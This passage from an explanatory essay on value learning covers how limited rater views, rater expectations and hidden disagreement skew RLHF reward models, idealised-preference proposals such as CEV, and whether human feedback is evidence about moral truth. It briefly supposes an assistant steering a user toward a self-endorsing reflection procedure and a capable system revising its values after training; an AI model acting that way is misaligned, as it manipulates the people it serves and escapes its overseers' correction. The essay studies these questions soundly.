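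Sometimes other clues resolve the ambiguity. In another of their three-state examples, two hidden states last for different lengths of time, so the delay before the rater next sees something informative is evidence of which one occurred. Suppose Alice doesn't mind waiting, but knows that taken pastries tend to arrive sooner, and thinks there is a 40% chance that an early pastry was taken and a 10% chance that a late one was. She then values an early pastry at −0.4 and a late one at 1.4. These values give two equations in two unknowns, and the only solution is −4 for a taken pastry and 2 for a bought one.

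The researchers also simulated four installation tasks. A learner that modelled the rater's view found the best policy in three of them, and a learner without that model found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings left the reward ambiguous in that task too.

Both the theory and the simulations give the learner a complete table of what raters believe after every possible observation. Nobody has such a table, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters believe about the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops such a model, in which raters form beliefs about features from what they see and base their judgement on those beliefs. For Alice, the feature would be whether someone paid for the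 pastry. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the same problem affects raters who are unsure what will happen next, even if they can see everything that has happened so far.

The missing information here is descriptive, because Alice already has a view about taking colleagues' pastries and would give it if she saw the order record. Showing every rater everything costs too much, but a company could do it for a small sample and combine the results with cheaper ratings. Raters could also question the model about what it did, but that helps only if its answers reflect the information it has, and researchers do not yet know how to ensure this.

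### What raters expect of the model

Raters also have to guess how a model will behave after training, and their guesses can affect their ratings even when they see every frame of a clip. Suppose a rater compares a clip of a self-driving car overtaking with one of it waiting behind a slower car. To her, the time saved is worth 1 and a crash is worth −20. If she thinks the car will crash 2% of the times it overtakes, overtaking is worth 0.6 to her and she prefers it. If she thinks it will crash 10% of the time, overtaking is worth −1 and she prefers waiting. A learner that assumes she expects 2% would have to value a crash at −100 to account for that −1, which is five times the true figure.

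*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) proposes a model of human raters that includes such expectations. In earlier models, raters either add up the rewards they see in the clip or judge each action as if the system would act perfectly from then on. In the new model, they judge each action by how well things would go if the system carried on as they expect.

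The paper also covers what raters ought to expect of the system being trained. They would usually be wrong to expect perfect behaviour, because training on a limited number of ratings rarely produces a perfect system. The best beliefs for raters to hold are those that lead them to give ratings that produce the best system the training can achieve. The "normative" in the title refers to this practical standard, which takes the rater's values as given. Under simplifying assumptions, including ratings without noise, a rater who misjudges the value of one action by δ reduces the trained system's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.9, an error of 1 reduces total reward by at most 10.

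To test the idea, the researchers simulated an agent that crosses a small grid with cliffs and moves at random some fraction of the time. Simulated raters assumed a fraction that could differ from the real one. When half the agent's moves were random, its average return was −7.36 if the raters knew this and −8.45 if they assumed no random moves, because it then learned to walk too close to the cliffs. When none of its moves were random, its return was 7.92 if the raters knew this and 3.47 if they assumed half were random. Correct assumptions gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At the other level, where 10% of moves were random, the agent did better when raters assumed none were.

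They then asked whether real people's ratings depend on such beliefs. They recruited 259 people online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group first watched a video of a car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that was riskier to imitate, and the other showed more cautious driving.

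After removing people who failed attention checks and making the groups equal in size, the researchers analysed 46 people in each. Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious ratings than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who had seen good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The study shows that a video can shift ratings, but it provides little evidence of how much beliefs distort the ratings that companies ordinarily collect.

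Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. A company could also ask raters how often they expect the system to fail and use their answers in its human model. The uncertainty is descriptive, as with the two doctors who made the same treatment decisions for different reasons.

### Raters who disagree

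Companies usually train one reward model on the pooled ratings of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, and the criterion, if some raters judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless.

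In their example, a chatbot advises American high-school students on applying to college, and its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and find other content more useful by 1 unit, while the remaining 20% find the grant information more useful by 20 units. Showing the grant information would then benefit users by 3.2 units on average. But if all users pick what they prefer, 80% of the ratings favour the other content. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these ratings gives the same result as if a single rater preferred the other content by 1.4 units and chose wrongly a fifth of the time, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant information.

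Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard fitting ranks options by their Borda count when data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. This explains the reversal in Xing's example, where B won 55% of its comparisons and A won 52.5%.

The Borda count can choose one option even when most people prefer another. If 60% of raters rank a croissant first, a bun second and an apple last, while the other 40% rank the bun first, the apple second and the croissant last, the Borda count chooses the bun.

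| Option | Wins against croissant | Wins against bun | Wins against apple | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Bun | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Apple | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The bun gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the croissant to the bun. If the company leaves out the apple, which everyone ranks below the bun, the croissant wins by 60% to 40%. The outcome therefore depends partly on which options the company includes.

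Raters who understand this have a reason to lie. If the croissant lovers claim to prefer the apple to the bun, the bun's average falls to 40%, the apple's rises to 50%, and the croissant wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that such incentives follow from known results about voting. A company would learn even less about what its raters value if they behaved this way.

As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the ratings. Trained on a mix of ratings for helpfulness and ratings for harmlessness, such a model detected the conflict without labels showing which ratings were which. Many "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to answer harmful requests, work by making these two aims conflict. Penalising answers with a wide range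 of scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken ones.

Recording who gave each rating would help more. The company could then learn that its raters form two groups, how large each group is and what each prefers, all of which are descriptive facts. It could also separate a single person's ratings by when they were given. If Alice rates breakfasts both at the counter and on Sunday evenings, and the assistant ignores the time, the fitted model combines the two sets of ratings and gives more weight to the larger set.

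Even if the company knows all this about its croissant lovers and bun lovers, it still has to choose one breakfast for the default menu. It would choose the croissant by majority rule but the bun by the Borda count. If it maximised average utility, the result would depend on how strongly each group feels, and people's choices don't provide a common scale for comparing that. Whose preferences should count, and by what rule, is a normative question. A company that trains a single reward model on pooled ratings answers it by using the Borda count, perhaps without intending to.

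## What people would value with more knowledge and reflection

Purchases and ratings record what people prefer at the time. If Alice would choose a different breakfast after a month without sugar, or after ten years of thinking about how she wants to live, her record so far does not contain that choice, and the assistant has to predict it. The target of the prediction is the output of an idealisation procedure I, applied to Alice as she is now:

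idealised preferences = I(Alice)

"Alice" stands for everything about her at the start. The procedure specifies what she learns and experiences, whom she talks to and how long she has. Modal uncertainty is uncertainty about the output of a fixed procedure, so the "informational" and "idealised" types in the value uncertainty taxonomy differ mainly in which procedure they use.

### What the procedure might be

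Philosophers proposed such procedures long before AI researchers needed them. Richard Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person calls the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Alice, for example, would picture the effects of sugar whenever she wanted a pastry, and her desire would count as rational if she still had it after some weeks.

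In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton treats the informed self as an adviser. He argues that what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller, Lonnie, craves milk, which would make him feel worse, while an informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Brandt's and Railton's proposals can give different answers. An informed Alice with perfect self-control might happily eat one pastry a week. But because she knows that the real Alice can't stop at one, she might want her to avoid the bakery.

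The best-known proposal written for AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humankind. The AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of people could offset a weak, confused one of 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, adds that if extrapolated people still disagree about pizza toppings,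 the AI should leave them alone.

Yudkowsky also describes how an extrapolation can go badly. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable or random. "Muddle" means it contradicts itself, as when Alice would resent both having a pastry and not having one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

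A third kind of proposal idealises the AI's utility function instead of the person. Yudkowsky, in *Ideal target*, considers an AI for which chocolate is worth 8 if the sky is blue and 5 if it isn't. An AI that gives a blue sky a probability of 0.9 will act as if chocolate were worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5, or 7.7. The ideal target is the value in the actual world, which is 8, or the value the AI would expect after updating on all accessible evidence. This definition is clear enough once somebody has written the rule that connects chocolate's value to the sky's colour. For Alice, the rule might be that a pastry is worth whatever she would think it worth after a month without sugar, and the AI would again need a way to predict her judgement.

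### Forecasts that can fail

A month is short enough for the assistant to test its prediction. It writes down a probability that Alice will say she would rather go without pastry, then asks her a month later.

One such test reveals little. Suppose the assistant's forecast is 70% and a rival's is 50%. If Alice does say she would rather go without, the odds in favour of the assistant's forecast rise by a factor of only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. If 70% is the right figure, each prediction raises the log-odds by an average of

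0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08

and it takes about 36 predictions to favour the assistant by 20 to 1. It would have to test its method on many people, and then assume that Alice is like them.

The test also doesn't show whether the month on the diet changed Alice's mind, since something else, such as a new job, may have changed it. To address this, researchers put some people on the diet and not others, then measure both groups repeatedly. *Impact of Nutritional Intervention on Taste Perception* describes how this worked in the trial whose low-sugar group came to find puddings sweeter. Everyone ate normally for a month, one group then cut its sugar by 40% for three months, and both groups ate what they liked in the fifth month, with taste tests every month. But this design gives the average effect on a group, not the effect on Alice, because nobody can observe her both on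 and off the diet over the same period.

These results are hard to predict from common sense. Before the Sweet Tooth trial, *Study protocol of the sweet tooth study* (Čad, Tang and colleagues, 2023) noted little evidence that a less sweet diet reduces a taste for sweetness. In the systematic review reported in *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, people who ate a lot of sweet food came to prefer it less in studies shorter than a month, but eating less of it for three to six months did not reduce people's preference.

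Views on public policy are closer to what CEV is about, and researchers have much more experience of changing the conditions under which people form them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The American polls are fairly large. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports 523 participants in the 2019 poll *America in One Room* and 962 in a 2021 poll on climate and energy.

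These polls provide before-and-after data for checking a prediction. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The researchers had six language models play the citizens. For each model, they created 498 simulated people based on real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six.

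Depending on the model, 29% to 89% of the simulated citizens favoured resuming at the start and 31% to 49% did at the end, so all six models got the majority wrong. The models missed the panel's final share by 10 to 29 points, while a forecast of no change in the panel's opinion would have missed it by 2.2. Telling each simulated citizen the real first answers of the person it simulated brought the final figures closer to the real result, mostly because the simulated citizens then took the side they were told.

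Discussion did not cause the simulated citizens' shift either, since those who only talked to themselves ended within 9 points of those who debated. The models also gave the real outcome correctly when the researchers asked for it directly, but the simulated panel still did not behave like the real one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Real participants had moderators and could question experts, while the simulated ones had three rounds of written turns. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In addition, the share of participants holding a view can stay stable while individuals change sides in both directions, and the published data do not show whether this happened.

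*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) makes a similar comparison between *America in One Room* and five models from 2024 and 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points. Personas played by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. Those played by Gemini, Claude and Llama became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, roughly five to seven times the human change, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. These figures come from only five questions, and the personas only read a briefing, while the people also deliberated.

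In a more worrying follow-up experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and the hostility of the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas fell by 0.75. Real people may also answer a second survey differently for no good reason, but this drop is three times the effect of a deliberative poll, which is a large change to get from unrelated reading. A simulated change of opinion is therefore poor evidence that anyone would change their mind for the reasons given to them. A model might do better if it forecast the results directly instead of playing the citizens, but a fair test would need polls whose results were not in its training data.

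### Procedures too long to run

Nobody can run the procedure in CEV, because it would take centuries and requires thinking faster than any human brain can. Predictions about its output have to extrapolate from procedures that people have tried. How far they can reasonably extrapolate depends on whether errors grow or shrink as the process continues.

Suppose the assistant can predict the effect of one month's reflection on Alice with 90% reliability. If one wrong prediction makes all the later ones wrong, its chance of being right about a year is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28%, and after five years it is below 1%. If reflection instead tends to bring people to the same view wherever they start, an early mistake matters little, and the prediction for ten years could be better than the one for a month. A one-month test can't distinguish these cases. Tests of a month, a year and five years would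 help, but they wouldn't show whether a view that had been stable for five years would last for fifty.

One might instead predict the output and show it to people. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. He is uneasy about it because an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be horrified by much that we regard as progress. Alice's agreement is a good test of a short extrapolation. If the extrapolation is long, her disgust might mean that the prediction is wrong or that she still has a lot to learn, and her approval is no easier to interpret.

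Yudkowsky would hold distant predictions to a higher standard before acting on them, especially when they favour doing something. If there is an 80% chance that our remote descendants would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, we need not fill our lives with cheesecake, but we should probably not destroy all of it. When spread and muddle are too great, he wants the AI to stop guessing and call a programmer or shut down. He sets a stricter limit for friends, who should not go beyond what the other person would readily agree to. Under that rule, Alice's assistant may skip the pastry if it contains something she doesn't know about and would object to, but not because the assistant predicts that she will give up sugar in 2040.

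### When there is no single answer to predict

So far the difficulty has been ignorance, which better forecasting could reduce. In other cases, even complete knowledge of Alice would not give the assistant a single answer.

The order of her experiences may matter. Suppose her enthusiasm for pastry is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A baking course would move it halfway to 1, and a book about diabetes would move it halfway to 0. If she takes the course first, her enthusiasm rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If she reads the book first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. She has the same experiences and learns the same facts either way, but she ends up leaning towards pastry only if the course comes last. A procedure defined only as "full information" could therefore produce either result.

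Something like this probably happens in real deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polling events, reports that participants' views changed order relative to one another instead of moving together. The support people expressed in a discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers gave good justifications. If hearing well-made arguments caused these changes, then what Alice would think after deliberating depends partly on who is in her discussion group. But the data could also fit a simpler explanation, that groups about to change their minds also voiced more support.

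Researchers could settle that by assigning people to groups and orders at random. There is no problem if order hardly matters, but if it does, they would learn how much it matters and not which order was right. Averaging over all orders is one more procedure, and it returns Alice to her starting enthusiasm of 0.5.

The counterfactual may also lack a determinate answer even for a fixed order. Sometimes the answer is partly a matter of chance. If Alice has a 30% probability of wanting a pastry after the month, that probability is a fact about her, and the assistant can try to estimate it. The problem is worse if we ask what Alice would want if she knew everything. That describes a mind so unlike hers that many different minds fit the description, and no fact about Alice determines which one is meant. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Fred, an imagined hunter-gatherer. Years of education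 might enable Fred to write the code for a beneficial AI, but differently educated Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might recognise none of them.

The two definitions of the ideal target differ here. If there is a fact about what people would value with more knowledge and reflection, but no accessible evidence reveals it, then the value in the actual world is one definite number, while the value after all accessible evidence is a mixture, as with the coin in the destroyed box. If there is no such fact, only the mixture remains, and its weights come from whoever set the prior.

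Two procedures can also each give a definite answer and still disagree. Hewitt and colleagues compared deliberative polls with a much shorter procedure, a chatbot conversation averaging ten minutes. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six language models, either about policies that earlier polls had covered or, for a control group, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average changes in opinion after the policy conversations were correlated with those after the polls, with no sign of this in the control group. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on average in the polls, while it widened by a negligible 0.03 after the conversations.

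Suppose we want to know what Americans would think about tax reform after considering it properly. The correlation suggests that choosing between a poll and a chatbot affects the direction of average opinion less than it affects how much disagreement remains. An AI that acted only where people's wishes agree, as in CEV, might therefore have more to act on if it used the polls. Hewitt and colleagues treat the polls as the standard because the process is balanced and most people could accept it as legitimate. Those are good reasons, but they don't come from the data on opinion change.

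### Is choosing the procedure a normative choice?

Brandt thought his procedure, cognitive psychotherapy, avoided the problem. He described it as value-free reflection because it adds only facts and logic and excludes praise, threats and the prestige of a teacher. It seems hard to object to correcting people's factual mistakes. Fred, for example, wants the diamond, and nobody would say that a procedure captured what he wants if it left him ignorant of where the diamond is.

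Fred's case is easy because his goal stays the same and only his belief about the means changes. Yudkowsky's next case is harder: Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky excludes the murder from Fred's volition. Few would object, but the facts about Fred include both the hatred and the wish to lose it, and removing the hatred gives priority to the wish. Arbital lists greater self-control among the changes that the extrapolation should make, but concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which. The same question arises when we ask whether Alice's Sunday plan should govern her Monday appetite. Arbital also concedes that even a phrase like "know more" seems value-laden.

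Brandt's procedure also involves such choices, because someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how vividly Alice should imagine them. If she pictured the digestion of every pastry in enough detail, she might lose her taste for all food, and most of us would not call that an improvement in her values. But to say that the exercise had gone too far, we would need a standard for how far it should go. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, could prefer whichever procedure best leads people to those truths, but would need some way to recognise them.

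A natural reply is to let the person choose which kinds of reflection count. CEV says that the extrapolation should itself proceed as people wish. If the assistant asked Alice, she might tell it to count what she would think after reading the medical evidence, but not after a week of advertising. Her answer is a descriptive fact about her, so evidence bears on it. If she has clear and stable views about how to improve her own judgement, following them is better than imposing a philosopher's procedure on her.

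But Alice's views about procedures can be as uninformed as her views about pastry. She may never have considered how a discussion group would affect her. If we instead ask which procedure she would choose after reflection, we need a procedure for that reflection and a reason for choosing it. Yudkowsky (2017) described a similar gap in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, writing that nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule for inferring people's values from observations of them, or a workable rule for learning such a rule.

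The regress could stop at a procedure that Alice would choose again after going through it. This condition is too easy to meet. Suppose the assistant could predict the following results perfectly.

| Procedure | What Alice then wants for breakfast | Procedure she would then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the medical evidence alone | No pastry | Discussion with friends |
| Discussion with friends | Pastry on Fridays | Discussion with friends |
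| A month at an anti-sugar retreat | No sugar ever again | The retreat |

The result depends on where the assistant starts, which the table doesn't determine. If it starts with the reading, Alice next chooses discussion with friends, and the process settles there. If it starts with the retreat, it stays with the retreat. Both end points are stable, and Alice would think whichever one she reached was right. An assistant that could steer her towards one of them would therefore have her approval afterwards.

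Yudkowsky acknowledges that different reasonable starting definitions of CEV might all lead to the same final one, or each might settle at an end point that is best by its own criterion. He accepts the second outcome as long as the results are good to live with, and adds that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

How much the choice of procedure matters is partly an empirical question. The assistant can gather evidence on whether reading, discussion and a quiet month would all lead Alice to the same breakfast. If they did, it would not have to choose between them. Almost any procedure will confirm that she doesn't want to be poisoned, but far fewer will give the same answer about Friday's pastry. The retreat gives a different answer from the other two, and someone has to judge that it is indoctrination and not insight before the assistant can set that difference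 aside.

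## Whether feedback is evidence about what ought to be valued

The assistant could ask other people whether the anti-sugar retreat teaches its guests or indoctrinates them, and whether Alice's health matters even if she doesn't care about it. The answers would be evidence of what those people think. If they are also evidence of what is true, feedback can reduce an AI's normative uncertainty. Otherwise, an assistant that starts with a probability of one half for the claim about Alice's health will keep that probability, however many people it asks.

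### The argument from necessary truth

Feedback bears on some moral questions. If a doctor says that a daily pastry will harm Alice, anyone who already thinks her health matters has a reason not to buy it for her. It is less clear whether feedback is evidence about basic moral claims, which connect descriptive facts to moral ones, such as "a person's health matters whatever she wants". Philosophers usually think that a claim of this kind, if true, is necessarily true, meaning that it holds in every possible world. On this view, a true claim of this kind would still have been true if Alice had been healthier or had never existed.

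On one account of evidence, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, evidence works by ruling out possible worlds. A wet pavement, for example, rules out the worlds in which the street stayed dry all night. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, sets out the difficulty this creates for basic moral claims. If a claim M is true in every possible world, it is true in all the worlds that remain after any evidence E, so

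P(M | E) = P(M and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1

Evidence cannot change the probability of M if M is true in every world or false in every world, because the probability is already 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Bayesian updating also needs the probability that people would endorse M if it were false, but if M is necessarily true, there are no worlds where it is false from which to calculate that probability.

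### Learning necessary truths from other people

The same argument would imply that nobody can learn arithmetic from a teacher. Someone who hasn't tried to factorise 9,991 can reasonably be unsure whether it is prime, and should become more confident that it isn't when a mathematician says so, even though 97 × 103 is 9,991 in every possible world. People evidently have to assign probabilities to claims they can't yet rule out, including some that will turn out to be impossible.

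Sepielli's solution is similar. He uses "epistemic" probabilities for moral claims. "There is a 70% chance that she will win" expresses the speaker's confidence without being a claim about the speaker, and it can be unreasonable however confident the speaker is. Sepielli finds it unsatisfying to treat moral probabilities simply as people's degrees of confidence, because a Nazi's great confidence in his moral views does not excuse what he did. The confidence must be well founded. Moral claims can have epistemic probabilities whether or not they are necessary. For example, some people think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley because it is worse to intend harm than to foresee it as a side effect. If that principle is false, it is more likely that one ought to push him, but not certain, because there may be other reasons not to.

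A further problem is that evidence is normally easier to know than what it is evidence for, as a barometer reading is easier to know than tomorrow's weather. But if people can know all basic moral truths by reflection alone, none of them seems easier to know than the others. Sepielli thinks solving this problem requires an account of how people acquire moral knowledge, which he leaves to others.

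Mathematicians appear to have such an account, because they have proofs. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, argues that this difference is smaller than it looks. A proof shows only that a theorem follows from axioms, and the axioms are often less obvious than the theorems. The Axiom of Replacement in set theory, for example, is plausible mainly because it implies results that mathematicians already found plausible. People similarly test moral principles against their judgments about particular cases. Few mathematicians have a serious opinion about which axioms are true, and those who do disagree. Edward Nelson even denied that every natural number has a successor.

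The comparison between a moral adviser and a mathematician is a good reply to the argument from necessity, but it is much less clear how to check the moral adviser. Anyone can check a mathematician's answer about a small number, for example by multiplying 97 by 103, before trusting her about a large one.

### Moral knowledge from experience

Some philosophers think that people learn moral truths through experience. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes a long-standing view that a moral sense lets people distinguish virtue from vice, as sight lets them distinguish blue from red. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, defends a related modern view. He supposes that there are moral truths and asks whether anything special prevents us from knowing them.

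Williamson argues that people can recognise wrongness in particular cases, much as they can recognise a giraffe or a rude remark. Someone who watches a kicking can sometimes see that it was wrong, just as they can see that it was deliberate. In another of his examples, someone learns from the news that a man was poisoned, and judges that the poisoning was premeditated and that it was wrong. Many philosophers would say that the second judgement must come from a general principle, such as "any action of this kind is wrong", together with the facts of the case. Williamson finds this implausible because people are usually surer of the verdict than of any such principle. Most principles simple enough to state have exceptions, and to find one convincing in the first place, people have to imagine cases that fit it and judge that those are wrong.

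If Williamson is right, raters may know that one answer is morally worse than another without being able to say why. Companies that train language models mostly collect verdicts on particular answers, which are the kind of moral judgement he thinks people make most reliably.

One objection is that people raised in a society that accepted slavery would have seen nothing wrong with it. Williamson replies that people raised in a society of flat-earthers would have thought the earth was flat, and this doesn't stop us from knowing that it is round. On his view, knowledge requires only that a person would not easily have gone wrong in similar cases, so people can be reliable about some matters and unreliable about others. People from two societies might each judge a gesture correctly at home, where they understand what it means, and misjudge it abroad. A company that accepted this view would want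 raters who know the setting of each question, and it would need to estimate their reliability separately for each kind of question.

### Feedback as moral testimony

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that Alice's health matters whatever she wants, and asks three people who judge independently. Each gives the correct verdict with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. An endorsement is then r/(1 − r) times as likely if the claim is true, so n endorsements give

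posterior odds = prior odds × (r / (1 − r))ⁿ

If the three people are each right 70% of the time, each endorsement multiplies the odds by 2.33. Together they multiply the odds by 12.7 and raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.93. If they are right 50% of the time, the probability stays at 0.5. If they are right 30% of the time, their support counts against the claim and the probability falls to 0.07. Their answers are the same in every case, so the conclusion depends entirely on r, how often each person is right.

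Many people would find it odd to adopt a moral view on someone else's word, even if that person were probably right. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* discusses a puzzle about this from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. It seems fine for Luc to believe that Tartu is in Estonia only because a geography expert told him so, but wrong for John to believe that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie told him so. If there are moral facts for experts to discover, the two cases should be alike. The paper's explanation is that moral advisers are usually no better placed to judge than the people they advise, and it is odd to defer to an equal. This objection to deference would be weaker for an AI without good moral judgement of its own.

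Williamson thinks deference is sometimes better even between people. A man who fears that self-interest is distorting his judgement might reasonably commit to following a friend's verdict. A community might defer to a wise woman whose advice has generally led to outcomes that almost everyone later regards as fair. But that record consists of further moral opinions, so it is evidence of her reliability only if those opinions are reliable.

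### Calibrating moral raters

We can find out whether a weather forecaster is right 70% of the time by comparing the forecasts with the weather. To check moral raters in the same way, the assistant would need a list of moral claims that it already knew to be true or false, and it cannot get this list from the raters.

How often the raters agree is informative, but only up to a point. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

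0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Two raters who are each right 30% of the time agree with probability 0.58, as do two who are each right 70% of the time. Agreement can therefore show how far raters' accuracy is from chance, but not whether it is above or below. The ambiguity has the same form as the one between Alice and her mirror image. If the assistant is 80% confident that its raters are right 70% of the time, and otherwise thinks they are right 30% of the time, three endorsements raise the probability that the endorsed judgment is right from 0.5 to 0.76. Further endorsements cannot raise it above 0.8.

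The assistant could test raters on claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that burning babies for fun is wrong. This assumes that we know some moral truths, which most people will grant. But a rater who passes may still be wrong about every difficult question. Clarke-Doane similarly notes that even Nelson's strange arithmetic includes 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks undisputed moral claims help as little in settling the rest of morality as that sum does in settling the rest of arithmetic.

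Williamson gives a reason to rule out the 30% case. Words get their meaning partly from how people use them, so if a community applied "wrong" mainly to actions that were not wrong, it would be better to conclude that its word meant something else. He argues that a correct interpretation of moral language therefore has to credit its speakers with a good deal of knowledge. This is a reasonable ground to think that whole communities are not systematically wrong about morality. It does not show whether they are right 70% or 55% of the time on disputed questions, which are the only ones the assistant needs to ask about.

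### Raters who share a source

The calculation also assumed that the three people judged independently. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), companies have annotators rate outputs "according to a policy that tells them what to prefer". If all three raters simply apply the policy, and the policy is right 70% of the time, their endorsements count as one and raise the probability only to 0.7.

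Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the raters all follow the policy and an even chance that they judge for themselves, and that the policy and each rater's own judgment are both right 70% of the time. Three endorsements then raise the probability that the claim is true to 0.76, but ten raise it only to 0.71, so a larger unanimous panel can be weaker evidence than a smaller one. This happens because ten independent raters would all endorse a true claim less than 3% of the time, so when ten agree, the assistant should suspect that they are following the policy.

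Raters' judgments can also have a common source without any policy. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) describes the suspicion that people's moral views reflect private interest, cultural practice or biology more than moral facts. Raters recruited from many cultures still share the same evolutionary history.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain evolutionary debunking arguments with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Debunkers claim that natural selection worked like the pill, favouring moral attitudes that helped our ancestors cooperate and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct.

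A sound argument of this kind would set the raters' reliability in the calculation to 50%, not 30%, because it removes their support for the claim without being evidence against it. It would also mean that their errors are correlated. Suppose the assistant considers two possibilities equally likely. In one, raters judge independently and are right 70% of the time. In the other, evolution has given them all the same verdict, which is as likely to be wrong as right. Three endorsements then raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.62, but ten raise it only to 0.51.

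Whether any such argument succeeds is very controversial. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, notes that evolution also shaped our eyes and ears, and that debunkers claim we have no reason to expect the same accuracy from our values. *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents debunkers with a dilemma. Either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we do but can correct them. Debunkers have no answer key either. They cannot show that evolution led us astray by comparing our moral beliefs with the moral truth, just as the assistant cannot use that comparison to show that its raters are reliable. The dispute is largely about what to assume about a source that nobody can check. Debunkers assume it is no better than chance until someone explains why it would be accurate, while their opponents trust it until someone finds a specific fault.

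Some debunking arguments allege specific faults. Dale and Saad describe arguments that evolution explains away our taste for retribution, our preference for our own interests and our low regard for other species. If one of these arguments is sound, the assistant should trust its raters less on that subject but can trust them as before on others. Dale and Saad's example is a bias against digital minds that people have only because our ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with any.

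Even unsound debunking arguments can affect an AI. Dale and Saad point out that a capable system may come across such arguments after training and revise its values in response. They doubt that developers could prevent this by withholding the arguments, since the system could find or reconstruct them and might conclude that they were withheld because they were good. Training the system to accept only the plausible arguments is also risky. A system that learned to dismiss speciesism as a product of tribal instincts might also dismiss the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

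### What moral information is worth

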